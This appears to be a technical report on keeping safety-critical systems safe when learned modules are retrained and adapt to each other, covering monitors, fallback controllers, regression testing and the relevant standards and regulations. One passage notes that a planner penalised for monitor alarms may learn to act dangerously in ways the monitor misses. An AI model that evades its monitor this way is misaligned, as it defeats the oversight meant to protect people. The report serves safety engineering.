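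A team that can't retrain the new module can keep the old one running beside it. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) tested three neural retrievers as replacements for keyword search on three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when each retriever could return only one passage, the replacements failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions for which keyword search had found a relevant passage. Giving the language model both retrievers' lists guarantees that none of these questions are lost, but the model may have to process twice as much text. Merging the two lists into one list of ten passages is a compromise. For one retriever and collection, it reduced the lost questions from 97 to 23, but it also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873.

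Losing a passage does not always spoil an answer. On another collection, Irankhah and Arif gave a language model the old and new passages for 143 questions where one replacement had lost a passage. The model's answer changed from right to wrong on only 24 questions, because it had already answered the other 119 incorrectly with the old passages. A stronger model might have answered more questions correctly with the old passages and then lost more of those correct answers.

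Another option is to send only risky cases to the old version, but the team must then predict which those are. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signs on updates to open-weight language models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement between the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No sign was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely helped. Measuring disagreement also requires running both versions.

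Compatible training protects against fewer failures than its name suggests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updated models that still classify an image correctly but misclassify it after a tiny alteration, even though the old model classified the altered image correctly. A downstream module may also depend on the old model's mistakes, as in the correction cascade described earlier. Bansal and colleagues tried a penalty that makes the new model imitate the old one, including its mistakes. This might protect such a cascade, but only by making those mistakes less likely to be corrected.

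### Limits at the interface

Interface limits allow a new version of a component to give different answers, as long as its outputs keep a stated meaning or stay within a stated range. The weakest limit is calibration. If a detector is calibrated, 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are real. A team can recalibrate each version on fresh labelled data without retraining the network, so the planner's thresholds keep their meaning.

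Calibrating each version of a detector doesn't ensure that the same objects pass a planner's score threshold. Suppose 90% of the detector's candidate objects are real. One version gives every candidate a score of 0.9, while another gives the real ones 1 and the others 0. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a planner that ignores scores below 0.8 will react to every false candidate from the first version and to none from the second.

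Declared ranges give a stronger guarantee. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated racing car to drive on tracks built from five kinds of segment. Each kind has its own neural controller, an entry region and an exit region. They proved that the car always gets from the entry region to the exit region without hitting a wall, and that every exit region fits the entry region of every possible next segment. With five kinds of segment there are 25 possible joins, and the proofs together cover tracks of any length, including the roughly 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 segments.

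Retraining the controller for left turns could invalidate the proof for straight segments as well as the one for left turns, even though the declared regions stay the same. Another network chooses which controller to use from the laser readings, and it can choose wrongly, so the proof for a straight segment has to allow for moments when the left-turn controller is steering.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a contract that lists, for each true state of the car, every reading that the perception module may report. The module must never report a reading outside the list, and the car must stay safe whatever listed reading it receives. As with the taxiing aircraft, a team that updates perception has to check only the first condition, in principle, but a change to the controller requires checking the second again.

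In use, the car has the reading but not the true state, so the method applies the contract in reverse to estimate which states could have produced that reading. The controller then responds to the most dangerous of them. If the detector reports that the car ahead is 20 metres away but the true distance could be as little as 14, the controller acts as if it were 14.

The researchers tested the correction in 54 simulated driving scenarios, most of them in heavy fog or rain. With perfect perception, all were safe. With the real perception networks, 45 ended in a collision or a departure from the lane, and the correction made 33 of these safe. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had fallen outside the estimated set, which contained the true state for only 91.2% of new test data. The network that estimates the set learned from one perception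 system's errors, so it would need new data when that system changes.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A proof is no use if nobody notices that its assumptions have failed. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate during operation how likely it is that a safety proof still applies. Their procedure has three steps:

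1. Engineers prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions. A₁ might state that the vehicle is in a region from which it can avoid danger, and A₂ that it moves as its equations predict.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on recorded runs.
3. They combine these probabilities according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply the monitors' outputs, M₁ and M₂.

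If the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong this can be. If each monitor's output differs from the true frequency by at most e₁ or e₂, the average error of the product is no more than the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂,

where Var is the variance of a monitor's output. With errors of at most 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for each monitor, the limit is about 0.14. To turn this into a limit for safety itself, they add one term for safe behaviour that the model of the system omits and another for runs that stay safe although an assumption fails.

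The proof covers only two monitors, and it requires the assumptions to hold or fail independently once the combined confidence is known. If they don't, the direction of the error depends on whether the proof needs both assumptions or only one. Suppose each assumption holds 90% of the time and they always fail together. If the proof needs both, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.81, which errs on the safe side because the true probability is 0.9. If it needs only one, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 0.99, which overstates the true probability of 0.9.

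Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural controllers. An underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Some runs broke an assumption, for example because the hill was steeper or a fin was stuck. In the table, ranking is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the vehicle was safe.

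| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's state only | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Equations of motion only | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |

The product did better than either monitor in every column, though only slightly in the last. In the worst band of scores, it still overstated the frequency of safety by about 0.18 for both vehicles. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence scores as an early warning instead of a final judgement. A statistical rule fitted to joint recordings of both monitors ranked the underwater cases much better, at 0.917, but a team would probably have to refit it whenever either monitor changed.

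The method handles changed surroundings better than changed software. The proof in the first step covers one particular neural controller, so retraining it requires a new proof. Replacing a sensor may leave the proof intact, but the monitors were calibrated on runs with the old sensor.

### Fallback controllers and monitors that adapt

When confidence in a learned controller drops, another controller has to take over. In a Simplex architecture, the backup is a simple, verified controller, and a switch gives it control before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if switching takes half a second. Switching must therefore begin while at least 50 metres of road are clear.

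That calculation doesn't use the learned planner, so the planner's team can retrain it as often as they like. But the guarantee depends on the brakes and on whatever measures the clear distance. If the fallback uses the planner's detector and that detector misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the fallback fail. Stopping or pulling over can also be the wrong response, as the Cruise crash showed.

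A switch that is too cautious can make the system useless, as with the taxiing monitor that was almost certain to abort a long enough trip. Gopinath therefore recommends specifying what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do, because a system that refuses every task satisfies any list of prohibitions.

The monitor may itself be a learned module that its team keeps retraining. Suppose it triggers the fallback whenever it predicts a crash. When the fallback prevents the crash, the record looks like a false alarm, as in the earlier hospital example, so a monitor retrained on such records will learn not to trigger the fallback in the cases where doing so was most useful. To label these records correctly, the team has to estimate what would have happened without the fallback, for example by continuing the drive in a simulator.

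The planner can adapt to the monitor as well. If training penalises the planner for every alarm, it may learn to drive more safely, or to drive dangerously in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Freezing the monitor prevents the two from adapting to each other, but the monitor can then become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that language models trained to judge a strong model's answers were less accurate on a weaker model's answers, though about as good as judges trained on the weaker answers. A team should therefore check a frozen monitor against independent labels whenever the modules it checks change.

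### Slowing or breaking the loop

Damping slows the rate at which a module changes. In each round, the team moves the module only a fraction of the way from its current setting to the one that best fits the latest data. This helps with some kinds of instability but not others.

In the earlier example of the predictor and planner, both deviations grew by a factor of 1.2 per round and passed the safe limit of 3 in round 7. If both teams move only halfway, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1, and the deviations pass the limit in round 12. If they move any fraction a of the full step, the factor is 1 + 0.2a, which is above 1 whenever a is above zero, so damping delays this failure but can't prevent it. If the modules instead overcorrect, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44. Half steps change the factor from −1.2 to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the deviations almost vanish after two rounds. This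 is why a lower learning rate could settle the 14 forecasting agents that kept overshooting.

A team can tell which case it has from its records. Deviations that alternate in sign suggest overshooting, which damping can fix, while steady growth in one direction means the modules' influence on each other needs to be weakened. Damping also slows useful corrections. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, making only half the correction in each update prolongs the danger. Like damping, staggered retraining, in which teams take turns, doesn't stop steady growth, as the earlier example showed, but it makes it clear which update caused a change.

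Data that the modules haven't influenced can stop the steady growth. Suppose a fraction r of the weight in each module's training goes to records with an average deviation of zero. The growth factor falls to 1.2 × (1 − r), which is below 1 when r exceeds one sixth. That threshold applies only to this simple example, and a team with a real stack would have to estimate its own.

One way to get such data is randomised exposure, in which the system ignores the model's recommendation in a small random share of decisions. For example, a bank might lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject. The random share can be much smaller than r, because the team can give these records more weight in training. If they make up 2% of the data, counting each one about 12 times gives them 20% of the total weight. However, this makes training more sensitive to chance variation in a small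 sample.

Random decisions are worse for some customers, and the data are little help in measuring rare dangers. With 10,000 random decisions, a team can estimate a 10% default rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But an event that happens on average once in 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of not appearing in that sample.

Developers can't let a car choose random manoeuvres near pedestrians, but they can randomly choose which footage people label, so that the detector no longer influences the selection. That footage will still include other drivers' reactions to the planner. To exclude those reactions, the developers would need recordings of human drivers on the same roads.

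A holdout group keeps a fixed, older stack while everyone else receives updates. After six months, the difference between the groups measures the combined effect of all the updates, which tests of one update at a time can miss. People in the holdout group go without improvements, so companies have a reason to keep it small. The comparison also weakens if the groups affect each other, for example by sharing roads.

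Small holdouts are of little use for measuring rare accidents. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and 1% of it is held back, the holdout covers 100,000 miles a month. At one serious crash per million miles, the holdout would have a serious crash about every ten months. The team would have to compare more frequent events, such as hard braking, and hope that their rate rises and falls with the crash rate.

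### Testing the whole system after each change

Whole-system testing uses the same tests while allowing everything else to change. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends it alongside separate analysis of the learned components.

In a closed-loop regression test, the old and new stacks drive through the same library of simulated scenarios, and the team compares the results case by case. As with negative flips, a higher total score can hide new failures, so the team should examine any new failures before release. It should also run the old stack twice, since some results may change by chance. If developers keep training on the scenarios that fail, the scores will eventually overstate safety, so part of the library should stay hidden from them.

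Evaluators may be tempted to reuse recordings because full reruns take more model requests. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that guide where a model zooms in on a screenshot before it clicks. When the model changes, the owner has to decide whether each program is still worth using. A full rerun takes two to four model requests per task. Replaying a recording takes one, because the new model is given the zoomed views that the old model selected.

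Replay is an open-loop test because it reuses the old model's zoomed views, while the new model might have looked somewhere else. It fell short mainly on tasks where none of those views contained the target. Even so, deciding by replay alone did at least as well as methods that added full reruns for a fixed share of tasks. But no program detectably switched between helping and harming after either model change, so the study couldn't show whether replay would catch such a switch, which is the case that matters most. The choice of benchmark also mattered a great deal. The same programs improved accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points on one benchmark, but on another they either made no difference or reduced it by up to 10.4 points.

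A stack soon has too many possible combinations of module versions to test them all. Five modules with three versions each can form 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If each combination needs 1,000 one-minute scenarios, one simulator running in real time would take about 169 days. Eighteen modules with three versions each can form more than 387 million combinations. But if the five teams install their ten updates one at a time, only 11 of the 243 combinations ever run, and the company can test each of those, which is a strong practical reason to release the stack as a unit.

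Co-adaptation makes 243 an underestimate of the number of possible version combinations. The figure is correct only if version 3 of the planner is the same regardless of earlier updates, but a planner trained on data from the current detector depends on which detector was running at the time. The ten updates can occur in 113,400 different orders, and each could lead to a somewhat different final stack.

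After these tests, a team can release the new stack to a few vehicles first and then to more, and return to the old one if problems appear. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need 150 days without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is below one per million miles, while a fleet of 1,000 would need 15 days.

An early stage of a release can miss feedback that depends on scale, because a few cars hardly change how other people drive. In the earlier forecasting model, the system settled with eight agents but not with nine, so a company that added agents one at a time would see eight successful stages before the failure. A trial can also end before slow feedback appears. A team can look for both problems by simulating a full-sized release through several rounds of driving and retraining, with every module allowed to adapt. In the predictor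 and planner example, seven rounds would expose the failure if the simulator correctly reproduced how other drivers respond to the car.

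## What safety standards and laws require when a component changes

Suppose a supplier retrains the pedestrian detector it sells to a car maker. On the supplier's test, the detector now finds 99.4% of pedestrians instead of 99%, but it gives different confidence scores and makes different mistakes. The planner that uses its detections comes from another firm and hasn't changed. The rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices all require somebody to check the new detector. They differ on whether anyone must test it together with the planner, and on whether an authority must approve the update before it goes into use.

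### Parts built on assumptions

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, a part like this detector can be developed as a safety element out of context, which is hardware or software that a supplier develops without a full definition of the vehicle system it will join. As Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains, the supplier fills the gaps with justified assumptions and derives the part's safety requirements, design and tests from them. The detector's supplier might assume that the car never exceeds 60 kilometres per hour and that the planner ignores objects scored below 0.8. The car maker must later confirm that these assumptions hold in its own vehicle, which makes the process a form of assume-guarantee reasoning that uses documents and reviews instead of proofs.

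ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, Part 8 of the standard, covers change management and work divided between firms. Before releasing the new detector, the supplier has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. The car maker then rechecks the assumptions and retests the integrated system as far as the analysis shows is necessary. Much depends on what the two firms documented at the start. If they specified a minimum detection rate but nothing about confidence scores, the new version meets every assumption and the planner's team may never hear that the scores have changed. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) described problems that arise with this approach when car makers, their suppliers and chip makers share the work.

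ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It doesn't cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing people in wheelchairs because its training pictures contained none. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024 as a specification one step short of a full standard, extends both to learned components, including their data and their monitoring after release.

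UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, applies to the vehicle as a whole. The developer maintains a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. When retraining affects that argument, the developer has to revise it. For the new detector, the developer would have to check every claim that relied on the old one, including claims about the planner.

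All these standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. Parts of ISO 26262 are due for replacement, including the current Part 9 (ISO, 2018), which has been awaiting revision since July 2024.

### Approving a vehicle and its updates

In many countries, including those of the EU, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) covers software updates to these vehicles and requires the maker to have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on others. The maker must also assess and record whether the update affects any approved system, or any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects an approved system, the maker may have to go back to the authority for approval.

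This addresses the detector case most directly, because the car maker has to consider the planner even though nobody has changed it. But the regulation prescribes a process and leaves the choice of tests to the maker. Engineers who trace dependencies through the software will find that the planner reads the detector's output, but not that the planner's next version will learn from drives the new detector influenced, because that connection runs through the training data.

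UN Regulation No. 171 (2024) on driver assistance also sets requirements for monitoring the system in operation and for modifying an approved vehicle type. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Global rules for driverless vehicles are close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June. On 28 July, the UN received one part of them, draft Regulation No. 185, for formal adoption (UN, 2026). Countries have six months from the notice to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

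According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits learned modules, because no fixed list of tests could anticipate every combination of versions. But it makes the assessor depend heavily on what the maker includes in its argument. If the safety case wrongly treats the planner's old test results as still valid, only an alert assessor or a run of incidents will expose the mistake.

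The details for updates were still unsettled in May 2026, when a list of remaining work on GlobalAutoRegs included "system updates and thresholds". Another document on the site proposes that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data and model development, alongside their existing systems for safety and software updates. If adopted, such a system could make teams record which components' outputs entered other components' training data.

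### Aircraft and modular safety cases

Aviation authorities still certify the whole aircraft, largely for the reasons Rushby gave, so an avionics supplier can't just send out a retrained network. The firm responsible for the approved design has to classify the change as minor or major, and the authority scrutinizes major changes more closely.

Modular safety cases are meant to avoid reopening the entire argument each time a component changes. Each module lists the claims it supports, the claims it needs from other modules, and the conditions under which those claims hold. In Pai's taxiing example, one module could support the claim that the detector finds the No Entry sign in at least 90% of images, and another the claim that the aircraft will confirm the sign often enough if the detector does so. After retraining the detector, the supplier renews the evidence for the first module. If the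 90% claim still holds, the argument in the second module should stand.

The argument may not hold if the claim leaves something out, such as Pai's assumption that misses are independent. A retrained network could keep its 90% rate but miss the sign in long runs of similar images, which would make a failure to confirm the sign far more likely. The evidence can also go out of date while the argument stays the same. If the second module cites simulations that engineers ran with the old detector, they need to repeat them. A modular case therefore has to record which versions produced each piece of evidence and which claims depend on which others.

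The main European text on learned components is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if their models finish learning before approval and stay frozen in operation. Each retraining therefore creates a new design, and the supplier has to repeat the affected work on data, training and verification. A 2026 EASA paper also lists configuration control, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment, so a retrained model would need more than a better score.

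This restriction rules out co-adaptation in flight, but not between releases.

The guidance is not law, but EASA began turning it into rules with a first proposal in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to individual branches of aviation.

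### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes together with the device if the manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

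A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results the version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a device has one function that marks possible tumours on a scan and another that estimates how likely each is to be malignant. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the first function as long as the new version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fresh test set. An update that meets this requirement can go to hospitals without further review, but changes outside the plan generally need a new application.

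For devices with several functions, the guidance also says the manufacturer should explain how each change would affect the device's other software functions and its hardware, how one planned change would affect another, and what all the changes would do together. In the example, the manufacturer would have to consider how any retraining of the tumour detector would affect the malignancy estimates before the FDA agrees to it.

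This goes further than most rules, but the manufacturer writes the assessment before the new versions exist, so it can't measure how two new models will interact. It can commit in the protocol to testing them together after each update, which would be more useful than any forecast. A plan may also allow automatic updates or updates that differ between hospitals, and the number of combinations to test could then grow very quickly.

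The plan covers one manufacturer's device. If another company's product makes the malignancy estimates, the plan doesn't by itself oblige that company to test anything, since its product hasn't changed.

### The EU's general law on AI

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants and many medical devices. Most of these requirements don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

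Cars and aircraft are mostly outside the EU AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, as Article 109 provides for vehicles. That duty has applied since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification if the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name) did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count.

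This resembles the FDA's approach. But for most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve its plan for later changes.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how the test can miss a harmful update. In its hypothetical hospital, four vendors supply four high-risk systems. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D uses System C's output to allocate beds.

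The vendor of A then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Because the vendor planned this change, it probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores with a different meaning, possibly outside the range their vendors tested. If A used to overestimate the risk for elderly patients, C may have monitored them more closely than its designers intended, and the better estimates would make its alarms less sensitive for these patients. The vendor of A has to test A, and the other vendors' systems haven't changed. CERRE finds it unclear where the modification lies in such a chain and who should be responsible.

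What the law requires seems to depend on where it draws the boundary of the system. Patients would face the same risk whether the four components were sold separately or together, but if one company sold them as a single system, the recalibration would be a change to that system, and the company would have to check whether the whole still complied.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. Most free and open-source components are exempt. A detector's supplier would therefore have to help the provider comply, and the two could agree on advance notice of every update. The Act doesn't explicitly require such notice, and according to CERRE, it contains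 little on how firms in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the rules generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. It is debatable whether retraining with the same architecture counts as a significant design change. A company could therefore have a reason to postpone a useful safety update or to describe it as insignificant.

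### What the Act's feedback rule covers

Article 15 is the only one of these rules that mentions feedback loops by name. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must design it to avoid, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The provider must also address any loops that remain.

The wording has two weaknesses for co-adapting modules. First, it applies to systems that continue to learn, which Recital 128 describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A detector that its supplier retrains monthly and releases as a new fixed version doesn't obviously fit that description, even though its outputs may shape its next training set. Second, the text seems to be written for a single system. A loop that passes through another company's planner might count as outputs influencing future input, but neither company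 would have the data to see the whole loop.

A broader sentence in Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. The vendor of System C would therefore have difficulty arguing that strange scores from System A were not its concern. But designing C to tolerate a range of scores is different from retesting it after each update to A.

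### Two modules that both keep changing

Here is how the regimes would treat the original case, or its equivalent in an aircraft or a hospital:

| Rules | Who tests what after the detector update | When an outside body must agree |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The supplier tests the detector; the car maker checks its assumptions and the integrated system | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The car maker assesses the effects on other systems, including the planner | If the update affects an approved system |
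| Aviation rules and EASA's guidance | The supplier verifies the new frozen model; the holder of the aircraft's design approval reviews the system's safety | For major changes |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer runs the tests in its plan | In advance, and again if an update goes beyond the plan |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | The provider tests its own system and decides whether the modification is substantial | For some kinds of system, after a substantial modification |

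One firm is responsible for a finished car, aircraft or single medical device, and it can be required to test the parts together. In CERRE's hospital example, no firm has that responsibility. The hospital connected the systems, but the Act treats it mainly as a user that must monitor them and report problems.

None of these rules expressly covers two modules that adapt to each other. The closest is the AI Act's requirement that monitoring after sale include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal co-adaptation if the providers shared their records. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could explain what the analysis should contain.

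The earlier example of the predictor and planner shows why reviewing each update separately isn't enough. Both modules' deviations grew by 20% per release and passed the safe limit of 3 in the seventh. If an approved plan let each new version deviate by up to 25% more than its predecessor, every release would satisfy the plan, including the unsafe seventh. If the plan instead allowed 25% more than the version the authority originally approved, the second release would fail, because the deviation would have grown from 1 to 1.44. The teams could then keep the first release, with both deviations at 1.2. Even if one team continued retraining, its module's deviation would settle at 1.8, below the safe limit.

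CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden on companies. Such a check would also compare the system with its original version, but it could come too late. A review after every fourth release would find a deviation of 2.07 the first time, still within the limit, and 4.30 the second time, after the car had become unsafe. Reviewers could prevent this at the first review only if they projected the trend over the next few rounds of retraining.
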